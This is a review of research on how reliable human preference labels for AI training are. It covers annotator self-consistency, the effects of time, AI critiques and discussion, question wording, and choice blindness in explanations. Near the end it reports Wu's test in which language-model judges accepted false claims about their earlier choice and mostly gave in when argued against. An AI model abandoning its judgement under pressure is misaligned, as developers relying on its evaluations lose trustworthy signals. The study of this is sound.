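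Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because these persist among people who passed attention checks and rated clear cases consistently, but they give no figures for this. They also found that age, income, politics and other traits hardly predicted an annotator's ratio, so a developer could not easily screen out inconsistent people in advance.

Another objection is that errors average out over many labels, or that a reward model could include a noise setting for each annotator. They answer that errors would not average out if they leaned towards leniency, and that a noise setting would not distinguish an annotator who has no view from one whose view depends on the wording. The strength of the first reply depends on the inconsistency ratio, but the second holds without it. They concede that they do not know how common these problems are in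 other datasets, or whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Planned repeats

An experiment can avoid many of these difficulties by deliberately showing annotators the same items again. Abercrombie and colleagues recruited people online to label 50 texts for each of four tasks and asked them to relabel the texts two weeks later. Of the 30 people who started, 16 completed everything.

| Task | Options | Two annotators agreed | One annotator agreed with their earlier label |
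|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 3 | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 3 | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All tasks | | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Every annotator's self-consistency was between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless people did not cause this result. An earlier study of hate speech found 74.5% over a similar interval. But Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately chose texts on which previous annotators had disagreed, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary material.

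These results suggest that much of the apparent disagreement between annotators is inconsistency within each annotator. Two annotators gave different labels 33.3% of the time, while one annotator's two labels differed 25.8% of the time. If all 16 annotators had held the same underlying views and wavered independently, the two rates would have been equal, so only the extra 7.5 percentage points are evidence of lasting differences between people. A project that collects one label from each annotator cannot distinguish inconsistency from lasting differences, and may mistake it for a difference in values.

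Abercrombie and colleagues also tried to distinguish subjective texts, on which people disagreed with each other but kept their own views, from ambiguous texts, on which people also changed their minds. Two researchers read and classified the texts, but they often disagreed, and their categories did not predict how consistent the labels were.

Two earlier studies that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed found that annotators became less consistent as the time between ratings grew, from a week to a month in one study and from minutes to days in the other. People may remember their answers after a few minutes, which would make their labels look more stable than they are.

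There is less evidence about preferences between chatbot responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same response after three days in 68% of comparisons. They seemed more consistent when their first preference was stronger. They repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had called the response "much better" and in 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". The gap has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so it could be chance. The researchers nevertheless dropped the slight preferences when they tested their models.

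Participants in that study judged answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT themselves, so they should have known what they wanted. The pairs were also easier to tell apart than most, because a language model had picked those with the largest differences. However, some of the 24 mismatches may have been mild, since participants could answer "about the same" the second time.

When an annotator's ratings and direct choices don't match, the reason is often a tie in one of them rather than a reversed preference. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students' ratings matched their own direct choices only 60% of the time, but the two favoured opposite responses in just 12% of cases. In the other 28%, the students expressed a preference by one method and none by the other. A developer who removes ties before calculating self-consistency would therefore get a much higher figure from the same people.

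An annotator can be almost perfectly consistent when a task has clear rules. For *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a specialist labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and made the same decision at least 99% of the time when the same wording came up again weeks or months later. The documents are full of stock phrases, and the study treats these figures as an upper limit.

On more interpretive tasks, even one expert can be consistent in some judgements and not in others. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story. Months later, the reader divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The roles came in much the same sequence but began one step earlier or later, so changes in an annotator's labels are not always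 random.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two chatbot responses were. They agreed little with each other about meaning (Krippendorff's alpha 0.33), but their own ratings were highly stable when they later rated the same pairs with the two responses swapped. Swapping the responses is a useful precaution for preference labels, because an annotator who always picks the response on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

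### Estimating an annotator's stable view

Repeated labels can also be used to estimate how often a single label departs from what the annotator usually thinks. If each answer matches a stable view with probability p, self-consistency is p² + (1 − p)², and working backwards gives:

p = (1 + √(2 × self-consistency − 1)) / 2

A self-consistency of 80% gives p = (1 + √0.6) / 2 ≈ 0.89, so about one label in nine departs from the annotator's stable view. This is lower than the one in five answers that change on repetition, because two answers differ when just one of them departs from that view. At 74.4%, the rate for offensive language, p is about 0.85. The formula assumes two options, so the three-option tasks would need a different one.

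This is the highest estimate of p for a given self-consistency. If the 80% came instead from firm views on some pairs and guesses on the rest, the average p would be only 0.80. Memory also makes the estimate too high. If annotators recalled and repeated their answers on a quarter of the pairs, an overall self-consistency of 80% would mean 73% on the other pairs, where p would be about 0.84.

Measuring one annotator's consistency takes many repeats, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per annotator. With 20 repeats, an observed consistency rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which is precise enough to spot someone answering at random but not to rank ordinary annotators.

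Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used estimates of self-consistency to separate each annotator's stable opinion from noise, then tested classifiers against those individual opinions. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) contrasts this method with the common practice of treating the majority vote as the single correct label.

A simplified example shows why this matters. Suppose 70% of annotators label a comment toxic, and each label matches its author's stable view with probability 0.89. If s is the share who really consider the comment toxic, then:

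0.70 = 0.89s + 0.11(1 − s), so s ≈ 0.76

Removing the noise makes the majority larger, but 24% of annotators still consider the comment acceptable. They would disagree with a classifier that labels it toxic, even though that label matches the majority vote.

On one toxicity task, this kind of correction lowered a classifier's score from 0.95 to 0.73. The score is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that standard tests greatly overstate how well such classifiers perform for the people who use them.

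A stable opinion in this sense is not the same as a considered label. If an annotator votes on a pair three times with p = 0.89, the majority vote matches their stable opinion about 96% of the time. But if all three votes are quick, the majority vote only measures their quick judgement more precisely.

When an annotator's two answers conflict, deciding which is better takes evidence from outside the labels. The second might be worse because the annotator was bored, or better because they had learned something. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares people's labels on the same texts before and after a longer period of annotation, and a changed label there may well reflect growing skill. One PRISM participant gave scores of 47 and 1 to the same response, which merely repeated the question. The 1 is clearly more accurate, but we know this only from reading the response. Two scores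 of 47 would have counted as perfectly consistent, even though 47 is the less accurate score.

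## Experiments that give judges more time, information or discussion

If a question has a known answer, an experimenter can check both the quick and the slower judgement against it. But many experiments use different people for each condition, so they can show whether time or help improves labels on average, not whether any particular annotator would change their mind.

### More time

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues collected quick and slow answers from the same people. In an estimation task, online volunteers judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and could not look anything up. In a political task, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the web. They gave each answer as a probability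 and could revise it as they got more time. The researchers calculated the correct answers to the estimation questions themselves and relied on PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, for the political statements.

| | Estimation | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the quick answer | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for the medium answer | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Further time for the slow answer | 180 seconds | 360 seconds |
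| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Judgements | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| Squared error of slow answers | 0.216 | 0.242 |

The squared error is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false), so always answering 50% scores 0.25. The slow answers were only slightly better. The two values in the table come from a benchmark in the paper, a hypothetical model that predicts everyone will end up certain of the truth. Because its predictions match the truth, its error in predicting people's slow answers is also the error of those answers.

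Slow answers were significantly more accurate than quick ones, but the gap was smaller than the researchers had hoped. They plotted the accuracy of quick answers without giving an average. People grew more confident with time, often moving from 50% towards 0% or 100%, but much of this confidence was misplaced. If their final probabilities had matched how often they were right, equally confident answers would have had a squared error of about 0.11.

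Participants could stop early, so some "slow" answers took less than 30 seconds. They also always gave a quick answer first, so anchoring may have limited the improvement, as it seems to have done in Bago and colleagues' headline experiment.

Ought, the research organisation that ran the project with Oxford researchers, says on its page *Predicting Slow Judgments* that one careful judgement could take five hours. The team's main aim was therefore to predict slow answers by combining a few slow judgements with many quick ones. To simulate having few slow judgements, Evans and colleagues hid most of the slow answers from their models during training. The table gives the lowest squared difference between predicted and actual slow answers that any model achieved.

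| Share of training cases that kept a slow answer | Estimation | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| 10% | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| 3% | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| No model, always predicting 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |

With slow answers for only 3% of cases, the models kept about two-thirds of their advantage over always predicting 50%. That is encouraging for anyone who can collect only a few careful labels, but the advantage was already small, especially for political statements. The test also made prediction harder than it would be in practice, because the researchers had removed the same person's quick answer to the same question for about 80% of the answers to be predicted. The models had to rely mostly on other people's answers, so the figures probably understate how well someone's quick answer predicts their own slow one.

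Evans and colleagues call their dataset problematic and advise against using it as a test. Both tasks also had correct answers. They asked researchers to rate how useful machine-learning papers were to their own work, which is closer to a preference, but too few volunteers took part.

### Written critiques

Annotators can also get help finding errors they would have missed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model at OpenAI to criticise summaries. In one example of the task, the critique corrects a summary that sets a story in a medieval kingdom instead of a video game.

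The researchers asked labellers to find as many faults as they could in summaries of long passages. Some worked alone and others saw eight critiques from the model. Each labeller saw a given passage only once, so nobody revised a label. Some summaries contained a deliberate flaw, and the person who had planted it checked whether the labellers had found it.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
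|---|---|---|
| Labellers found the deliberate flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid, according to the summary's author | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Model-written summaries that received any criticism | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The share of valid criticisms barely changed, but labellers with help made more criticisms overall, including more invalid ones. The figures imply about 0.39 invalid criticisms per misleading summary with help and 0.23 without. Even with help, labellers missed the deliberate flaw more than half the time.

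Labellers took only slightly longer with the critiques, so the improvement came from information, not time. They edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques they adopted, which makes the lower ratings of model-written summaries hard to interpret. Labellers may have noticed real faults, or the critiques may simply have made them harsher. The paper's check covered only the misleading summaries. The results also do not show that critiques improve pairwise preferences. Saunders and colleagues first tried having people compare answers, but found that task more difficult to work with.

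McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the method to code. They paid contractors to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then trained a model called CriticGPT to find such bugs. It caught substantially more than human reviewers did.

These reviewers took their time, spending a median of about 50 minutes on each review, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. The researchers think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they did not know some of the software libraries involved. More time would not necessarily have given them that knowledge.

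CriticGPT's critiques also contained more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people's did. Contractors who edited its critiques removed some of these, leaving a rate of false alarms between CriticGPT's and that of people working alone. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance of the two would produce the best labels, because they did not train a chatbot on labels collected with the critic's help.

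They did test whether critiques could change judgements of ordinary ChatGPT training data, most of which was not code. They ran the critic on answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to just 6% of "flawless" answers.

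The difference between 24% and 6% exaggerates the effect of reading a critique, because the 24% includes only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. If the critic had flagged a quarter of all "flawless" answers and the rest were fine, the reviewers would have lowered the ratings of 24% of that quarter, which is 6% of the total. The critic would still have saved work by showing people where to look, but would not have increased the number of errors they found. These items also had no independent correct answer, so some of the lower ratings may have been mistakes.

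False alarms are also a problem when AI critics check large datasets. In *ACT as Human* (2025), critics looked for errors in image labels, and false alarms amounted to roughly 5–15% of each dataset. For CIFAR10, a standard collection of about 50,000 images, the best critic flagged 2,692 correct labels, compared with 4,866 for random selection. Someone has to check each of these, and a reviewer who trusts the critic too much might replace a correct label with a wrong one.

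### Showing the evidence or the verdict

A critique gives annotators evidence and an opinion together. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) separated the two in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They recruited people online to check the accuracy of sentences from Gemini models' responses. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers tested ten versions of the assistant, which showed participants different parts of this work.

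They had "golden" labels from high-quality human raters for all 1,918 sentences. The labels were therefore independent of the participants, but as human judgements they could still contain errors.

Without help, individual participants were right 75.1% of the time. Their majority vote on each sentence had an accuracy of 80.6%, while the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. But the AI was less accurate than people when its confidence was low. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the participants' majority vote. Using people's labels for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

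The researchers then gave participants help with the 280 difficult sentences. When the assistant showed only search results and quotations, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. The AI's labels for the other sentences stayed the same, which implies that participants were right on about 85% of the difficult ones. They had been right on 71% without help, but those ratings came from an earlier round, so some of the improvement may be due to practice.

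Showing participants the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much. Shown only the evidence, they did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that people who are given the answer in a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would remove the benefit of asking them.

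Deferring to an AI can raise or lower a reviewer's accuracy, depending on the material. Suppose a reviewer is right as often as the majority vote in this experiment, but adopts the AI's verdict on a random half of the sentences. The reviewer's accuracy would rise from 80.6% to about 84% on the full dataset, but fall from 71.3% to about 66% on the 280 difficult sentences. A test on ordinary items could therefore make AI suggestions look helpful even if they misled annotators on hard cases, where developers often most want human judgement.

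Jain and colleagues also found that the evidence stopped helping once participants had improved at the task, and that the versions which pushed them towards an answer became harmful. A short trial may therefore be a poor guide to a long labelling project.

For subjective tasks, it is harder to tell whether an annotator who follows a suggestion has corrected an error or anchored on the suggestion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five annotators labelled each of 200 quotes in two collections. A control group worked without suggestions, while other annotators saw a language model's suggestions, either plain, marked as coming from AI, or highlighted in colour. Comparing these groups can show how far each format changes the labels, but not whether the changes are correct, because there is no answer key.

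Some evaluation tools have screens designed to limit anchoring. In *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), reviewers first see the label that an AI judge suggests, but they then have to choose a label themselves instead of clicking "approve" or "reject". Their labels become the standard for deciding which AI judges are reliable enough to use. If reviewers copy some of the AI's mistakes, judges that make the same mistakes will look more accurate than they are.

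Asking people to decide before they see the advice might work better. Jain and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which this reduced over-reliance. Developers would also get a first-pass label and a considered one from the same annotator, and could count the changes and check a sample of them.

### Discussion between annotators

Annotators can also get new information from each other. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) paired crowdworkers who had given different answers to a question and let them argue in a chat window. Both could then change their answers.

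The researchers used two tasks with correct answers. In one, workers read a sentence and decided whether it supported a claim, for example that a person had lived in a particular place. The other was a word-association task based on the game Codenames, in which workers chose from many possible answers.

| Task and method | Change in individual accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judging claims, one written counterargument | up 6.8 percentage points |
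| Judging claims, live discussion | up 16.7 percentage points |
| Word association, live discussion | up 32.1 percentage points (from 66.7% to 98.8%) |

These are net gains, so for every 100 answers about claims, workers must have changed at least 16 or 17 from wrong to right, and more if they also changed some from right to wrong. In the word task, they corrected at least 96% of the wrong answers.

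The gains also show that workers did more than give in to one another. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, so half of their answers are correct. If the more stubborn person always won, and stubborn people were no more likely to be right, half would still be correct on average after the discussion. Accuracy can rise only if the worker with the right answer persuades the other more often than the reverse.

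A live discussion has an advantage over a single written counterargument because each worker can reply to the other's particular mistake. Clear rules seem to have helped too. In early trials, arguments that referred to the instructions were more persuasive, so Chen and colleagues reorganised the instructions for judging claims into five rules with short names that workers could cite. They also trained and tested workers before letting them take part, because many early discussions had failed when one or both workers did not understand the task. The gains might be much smaller in a project with vague instructions or untrained annotators.

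Discussion does little to correct errors that everyone shares. *Cicero* starts a discussion only between people who disagree, so if all the annotators had preferred the fluent but wrong cake-pan answer, none of them would have had to defend it.

It is also unclear how well these results carry over to preferences. Two annotators can settle a dispute about whether a sentence supports a claim by consulting a rule, but there may be no rule for choosing between a warm reply and a concise one. If they agree after discussing that choice, one may have learned something or just got tired of arguing. Schaekermann and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of dispute in the title of their 2018 study of crowdworkers, *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*.

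*Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a different use of discussion, for items where people's uncertainty comes mainly from disagreement rather than ambiguity in the item. Annotators explain the criteria behind their judgements, then write a guideline together for similar cases. This could make later labels more consistent, but the guideline may just turn one group's taste into a rule. An annotator who changes a label to follow it has not necessarily changed their own preference.

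### Changing the question

An experimenter can change annotators' labels without giving them more time, by changing what they think the question means. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. It loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Participants learned these rules and then compared pairs of short paths.

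There are two sensible ways to make such a comparison. One is to add up the points collected along each path, which the researchers call partial return. The other is to measure how far each path fell short of the best possible play, which they call regret.

Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. Path A goes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, while path B goes three moves towards it and collects none.

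| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Points so far | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best total from there | −1 + 50 − 9 = 40 | −3 + 50 − 3 = 44 |
| Regret, if 44 is the best possible total | 4 | 0 |

With these numbers, the kind of formula that reward models use gives opposite predictions for the two methods. The probability of choosing A is sigmoid(−1 − (−3)) = 0.88 under partial return and sigmoid(0 − 4) = 0.02 under regret. Neither choice is a mistake, but researchers who assume the wrong method when training a reward model will misinterpret the label.

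The researchers tried several ways of moving people towards one method or the other, and compared the results with a control group.

| Change | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number for each path | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, then tested in another | 10 | Yes | No |
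| Reworded the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

For the rewording, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game that involved chance, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider the points they had collected and where the vehicle ended up. This wording did not significantly shift choices towards the intended quantity, but it did significantly shift them towards regret, which is a different quantity in that version.

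The changes usually helped a model learn the rules of the game from people's choices, but not always. When participants learned to calculate partial return and stayed in the same game, their choices fitted that method better, yet the model learned the rules less well from them than from the control group's choices.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret training failed in the second game because the calculation tired people out. Participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return. People in the control groups tended to choose in line with regret without any training, so the researchers suggest that encouraging fast, intuitive judgements of regret might work better than teaching people to calculate it. They did not test this. Even if they are right, the approach would work only where intuition already matches the quantity the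 developer wants, as it seems to in a simple game with familiar rules. The researchers also note that the difference between the methods largely disappears when annotators judge single chatbot responses, and they expect their approach to matter more for tasks with many steps.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared detailed scoring with overall preference by having 51 practising lawyers evaluate AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. For some tasks, the lawyers scored each answer against a rubric, a list of specific criteria that legal experts had written. For others, they chose the better of two answers. No lawyer used both methods on the same task, so the study contains no revised labels.

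The researchers instructed the model to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers, which gave them a quality ranking that did not depend on either evaluation method. The ranking was only rough, since an "excellent" answer could turn out worse than a "good" one. When another AI model compared answers from neighbouring levels, it picked the supposedly better one in only 69 out of 100 cases for one pair of levels and 67 out of 100 for the other.

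| | Rubric scores | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the supposedly better answer higher | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |

The difference looks much larger in the rank correlation than in the percentages because the researchers combined many lawyers' judgements before calculating the correlation. Each task had about 17 preferences for each pair of quality levels. If 17 independent votes are each right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right about 64% of the time.

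The quicker method therefore came closer to the intended order. The rubrics may have missed qualities that experienced lawyers recognise but find hard to list, much as Wilson and Schooler's students moved away from expert opinion when they evaluated every attribute of a course. In about three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion, answers from different quality levels also got the same score. Better rubrics might have done better. Rubric scores also show which criteria an answer failed, which a preference does not.

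Length may explain much of the advantage of overall preference. The supposedly better answers were usually longer, and choosing the longer one takes little time. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers rewrote the lower-quality answer to reverse which one was longer. They estimate that about 66% of preferences' margin over chance was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If the same share of the margin were removed from the 66.9% in the table, about 56% would remain, close to the result for rubrics. Rubric scores may also have benefited from length. Yang and colleagues do not treat the whole effect as a bias, because longer legal answers can be better if they cover more exceptions.

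## Stated reasons and whether they explain the choice

Yang and colleagues estimated that answer length accounted for much of the accuracy of their lawyers' overall preferences. Asking the lawyers for reasons might not have revealed this, because people often don't know what swayed them. Even someone who explains a choice sincerely can be rationalising, which means giving reasons that did not produce the choice.

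### Causes that people leave out

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller imbalance between chatbot responses. Their annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have happened to write more of the second responses, so position may not be the cause. If position did sway some annotators, their written justifications probably wouldn't show it.

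A stated reason can be true without being the cause of a choice. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did a word-association task. Memorising "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, saying instead that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

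Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their judgements by working out what would plausibly cause them. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and left a description of a baby's filthy crib out of some copies. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract. Yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the extract's impact, and students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect. If the readers had been observing their own reactions, they should have judged the description's effect more accurately than students who were guessing.

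People can also mistake an effect of their preference for its cause. In one study, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both, and then said that these had made them like him less. Similarly, an annotator might rate a chatbot response as less correct because of a poor overall impression, then give correctness as the reason for their preference. In HelpSteer2-Preference, differences in helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with preferences (0.90), but the same annotators gave the ratings just before the preferences, so the correlation does not show that one explains the other.

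Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to explain themselves wrongly, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations. They concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also expect people to explain themselves accurately when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible. An annotator who says they rejected a response for an obvious arithmetic mistake is therefore more believable than one who says they chose a response for its slightly better tone.

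### Explaining a choice one did not make

The stockings experiment compares groups, so it cannot show that a particular shopper's explanation was wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to test individuals, described in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present this method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work.

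Researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including swaps they reported noticing in later interviews, the figure was no more than 26%. The researchers call this failure choice blindness.

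Some explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had, so those features could not have been the reason for the original choice. Others must have been about the original face, such as one that praised the woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as the ordinary ones. Among participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted a swap.

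Johansson and colleagues also varied how long people had to choose. Those with unlimited time noticed more swaps than those with two or five seconds, but the groups did not differ overall in which faces they preferred. The extra time seems to have helped people remember or monitor their choices.

The experiment shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made. Ordinary explanations might be equally invented, or people might just be good at finding something to like in any face. Johansson and colleagues call the first possibility a "radical reading" of their results. They could not test it, because when someone explains a choice they really made, a genuine reason and an invented one can look the same.

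### Swapped choices in an annotation task

Wu adapted this method to chatbot responses with 50 participants from an online recruitment site. Each participant compared 20 pairs of short responses from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, shown side by side, and clicked on the better one. Ten of the comparisons were each followed by a new page that showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written justification. Six of these pages showed the response the participant had chosen, and the other four showed the one they had rejected.

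Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so by this measure they missed 182 (91%). Wu gives a 95% interval of 86% to 94%, but this treats the swaps as independent, although they came from only 50 people. Thirty-nine people never objected, so the other 11 made all 18 objections.

Wu then had the explanations sorted by the response they referred to.

| Explanation | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
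| Objects to the swap | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Matches the original choice | 69 | 34.5% | Praises details about Columbus's plans that only the chosen response had |
| Matches the response shown | 42 | 21.0% | Praises a list of steps that only the rejected response had |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

In one case, a user asked why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant chose a response that linked the name to the planet Venus shining in the morning sky. The next page showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information" and repeated the claim about brightness.

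This example is not typical. Among the unnoticed swaps, 111 explanations matched one of the two responses, and 69 of those (62%) matched the one the participant had chosen. These participants may have written from memory without rereading the page, which would have left them little chance of noticing the swap.

The 42 explanations that matched the rejected response are the best evidence of rationalisation, but some of the participants who wrote them may have had only a slight preference. If the page presents a response as their choice and asks what is good about it, they can describe its real merits without falsely remembering that they chose it.

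### Why 91% is not an error rate

The 91% does not measure how many labels in a normal dataset are wrong. The clicks in this experiment were genuine first-pass labels, and the swaps changed only what participants saw next. Wu argues that the label would be corrupted even if some participants noticed a swap and kept quiet, but an ordinary labelling project does not replace the annotator's click after recording it.

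The result matters more if a project relies on annotators to catch mistakes. If a software fault marks the wrong response as the winner, or a supervisor shows annotators a list of winning responses and asks them to confirm their old labels, many errors could get through. Wu mentions a scoring fault in UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, that went undiscovered for months after the dataset's release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

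Annotators might catch more errors if they could see both responses, as they can on many professional platforms. Wu's participants saw only one response while explaining their choice, and nothing showed where it had been on the previous page. In an experiment by Vogel, Hall and colleagues (*The right face at the wrong place*, 2024), people confidently rejected outcomes they wanted if they had reached them through an incorrect action. This suggests that people identify a choice partly by what they did to make it, and Wu's participants had no such clue.

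Wu's definition of noticing was also strict. A participant had to write that the response shown was not the one they had selected, and complaints about its quality did not count. Johansson and colleagues counted any sign during the swap that something seemed wrong, so the similarity between their 13% and Wu's 9% is less informative than it looks. Nine of Wu's participants never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. They may have noticed at the time and said nothing, or worked it out only when asked.

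Language models did the first sorting of the explanations. Two of these raters agreed perfectly on which ones contained an objection, but that is easier to judge than which response a short explanation refers to. Four raters made the initial decisions, and Wu reports a manual check of every one. Three more raters then reviewed the explanations that seemed to match the response shown, and 13 of these changed category, a large number for a group that ended up with 42. Wu accepts that further checks by people would help.

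Wu did not sort the explanations from ordinary trials in this way. Two responses to the same question are often similar, so an explanation of an unswapped choice might sometimes seem to match the rejected response. Without that comparison, we don't know how many of the 42 cases are due to the swap and how many to the difficulty of matching explanations to responses.

Reading the explanations might still catch more errors than waiting for annotators to object. A reviewer who compared each explanation with the response on the page could find the 18 objections and the 69 explanations that matched the original choice, or 43.5% of the swaps, compared with 9% from objections alone. The 71 vague explanations wouldn't help the reviewer, and the remaining 42 would seem to confirm the wrong response. We also don't know how many correct labels the reviewer would question by mistake.

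Wu ran a parallel test on 15 language models acting as judges. Each model chose a response and gave its reasons, and the next message calmly claimed that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. The models' earlier reasons were still in the conversation, which gave them an advantage over the human participants. When the models gave a choice without reasons, four accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. In a separate condition, run on 13 models, the message described the model's choice correctly but argued that the other response was much better. The median rate of giving in was 91.4%. The models include GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the figures may not hold for newer judges.

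### Collecting reasons with labels

A reason can be useful even if it did not cause the choice. If the visitor who voted for the wrong cake-pan answer had written "it correctly says the pans are the same size", a reviewer could have checked the claim and discarded the label, whether or not it was the real reason for the vote. But an explanation like "Good response. I like it" contains nothing to check.

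For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rated both responses on five qualities, then chose a preference and wrote a justification. They could say that neither response was valid, but they could not declare a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look closely at small differences. So an annotator with no preference had to pick a winner and then justify the choice.

Agreement on the raw preferences was only moderate (weighted kappa 0.489). For 22% of the tasks left after filtering, the annotators' preferences averaged about zero. Since nobody could choose zero, annotators must have disagreed about which response was better in these tasks, with each side giving reasons for its choice.

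The one or two sentences that Wang and colleagues required for HelpSteer3-Preference are probably too short to explain a judgement that weighed several grounds.

If reasons are optional, most annotators may not give any. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 60 pairs of stories and made six judgements about each pair. They made 2,520 judgements but wrote only 112 justifications. Even if each justification covered all six judgements of a pair, the students explained at most 27% of their comparisons. The comparisons they explained may also have been unusually clear or difficult.

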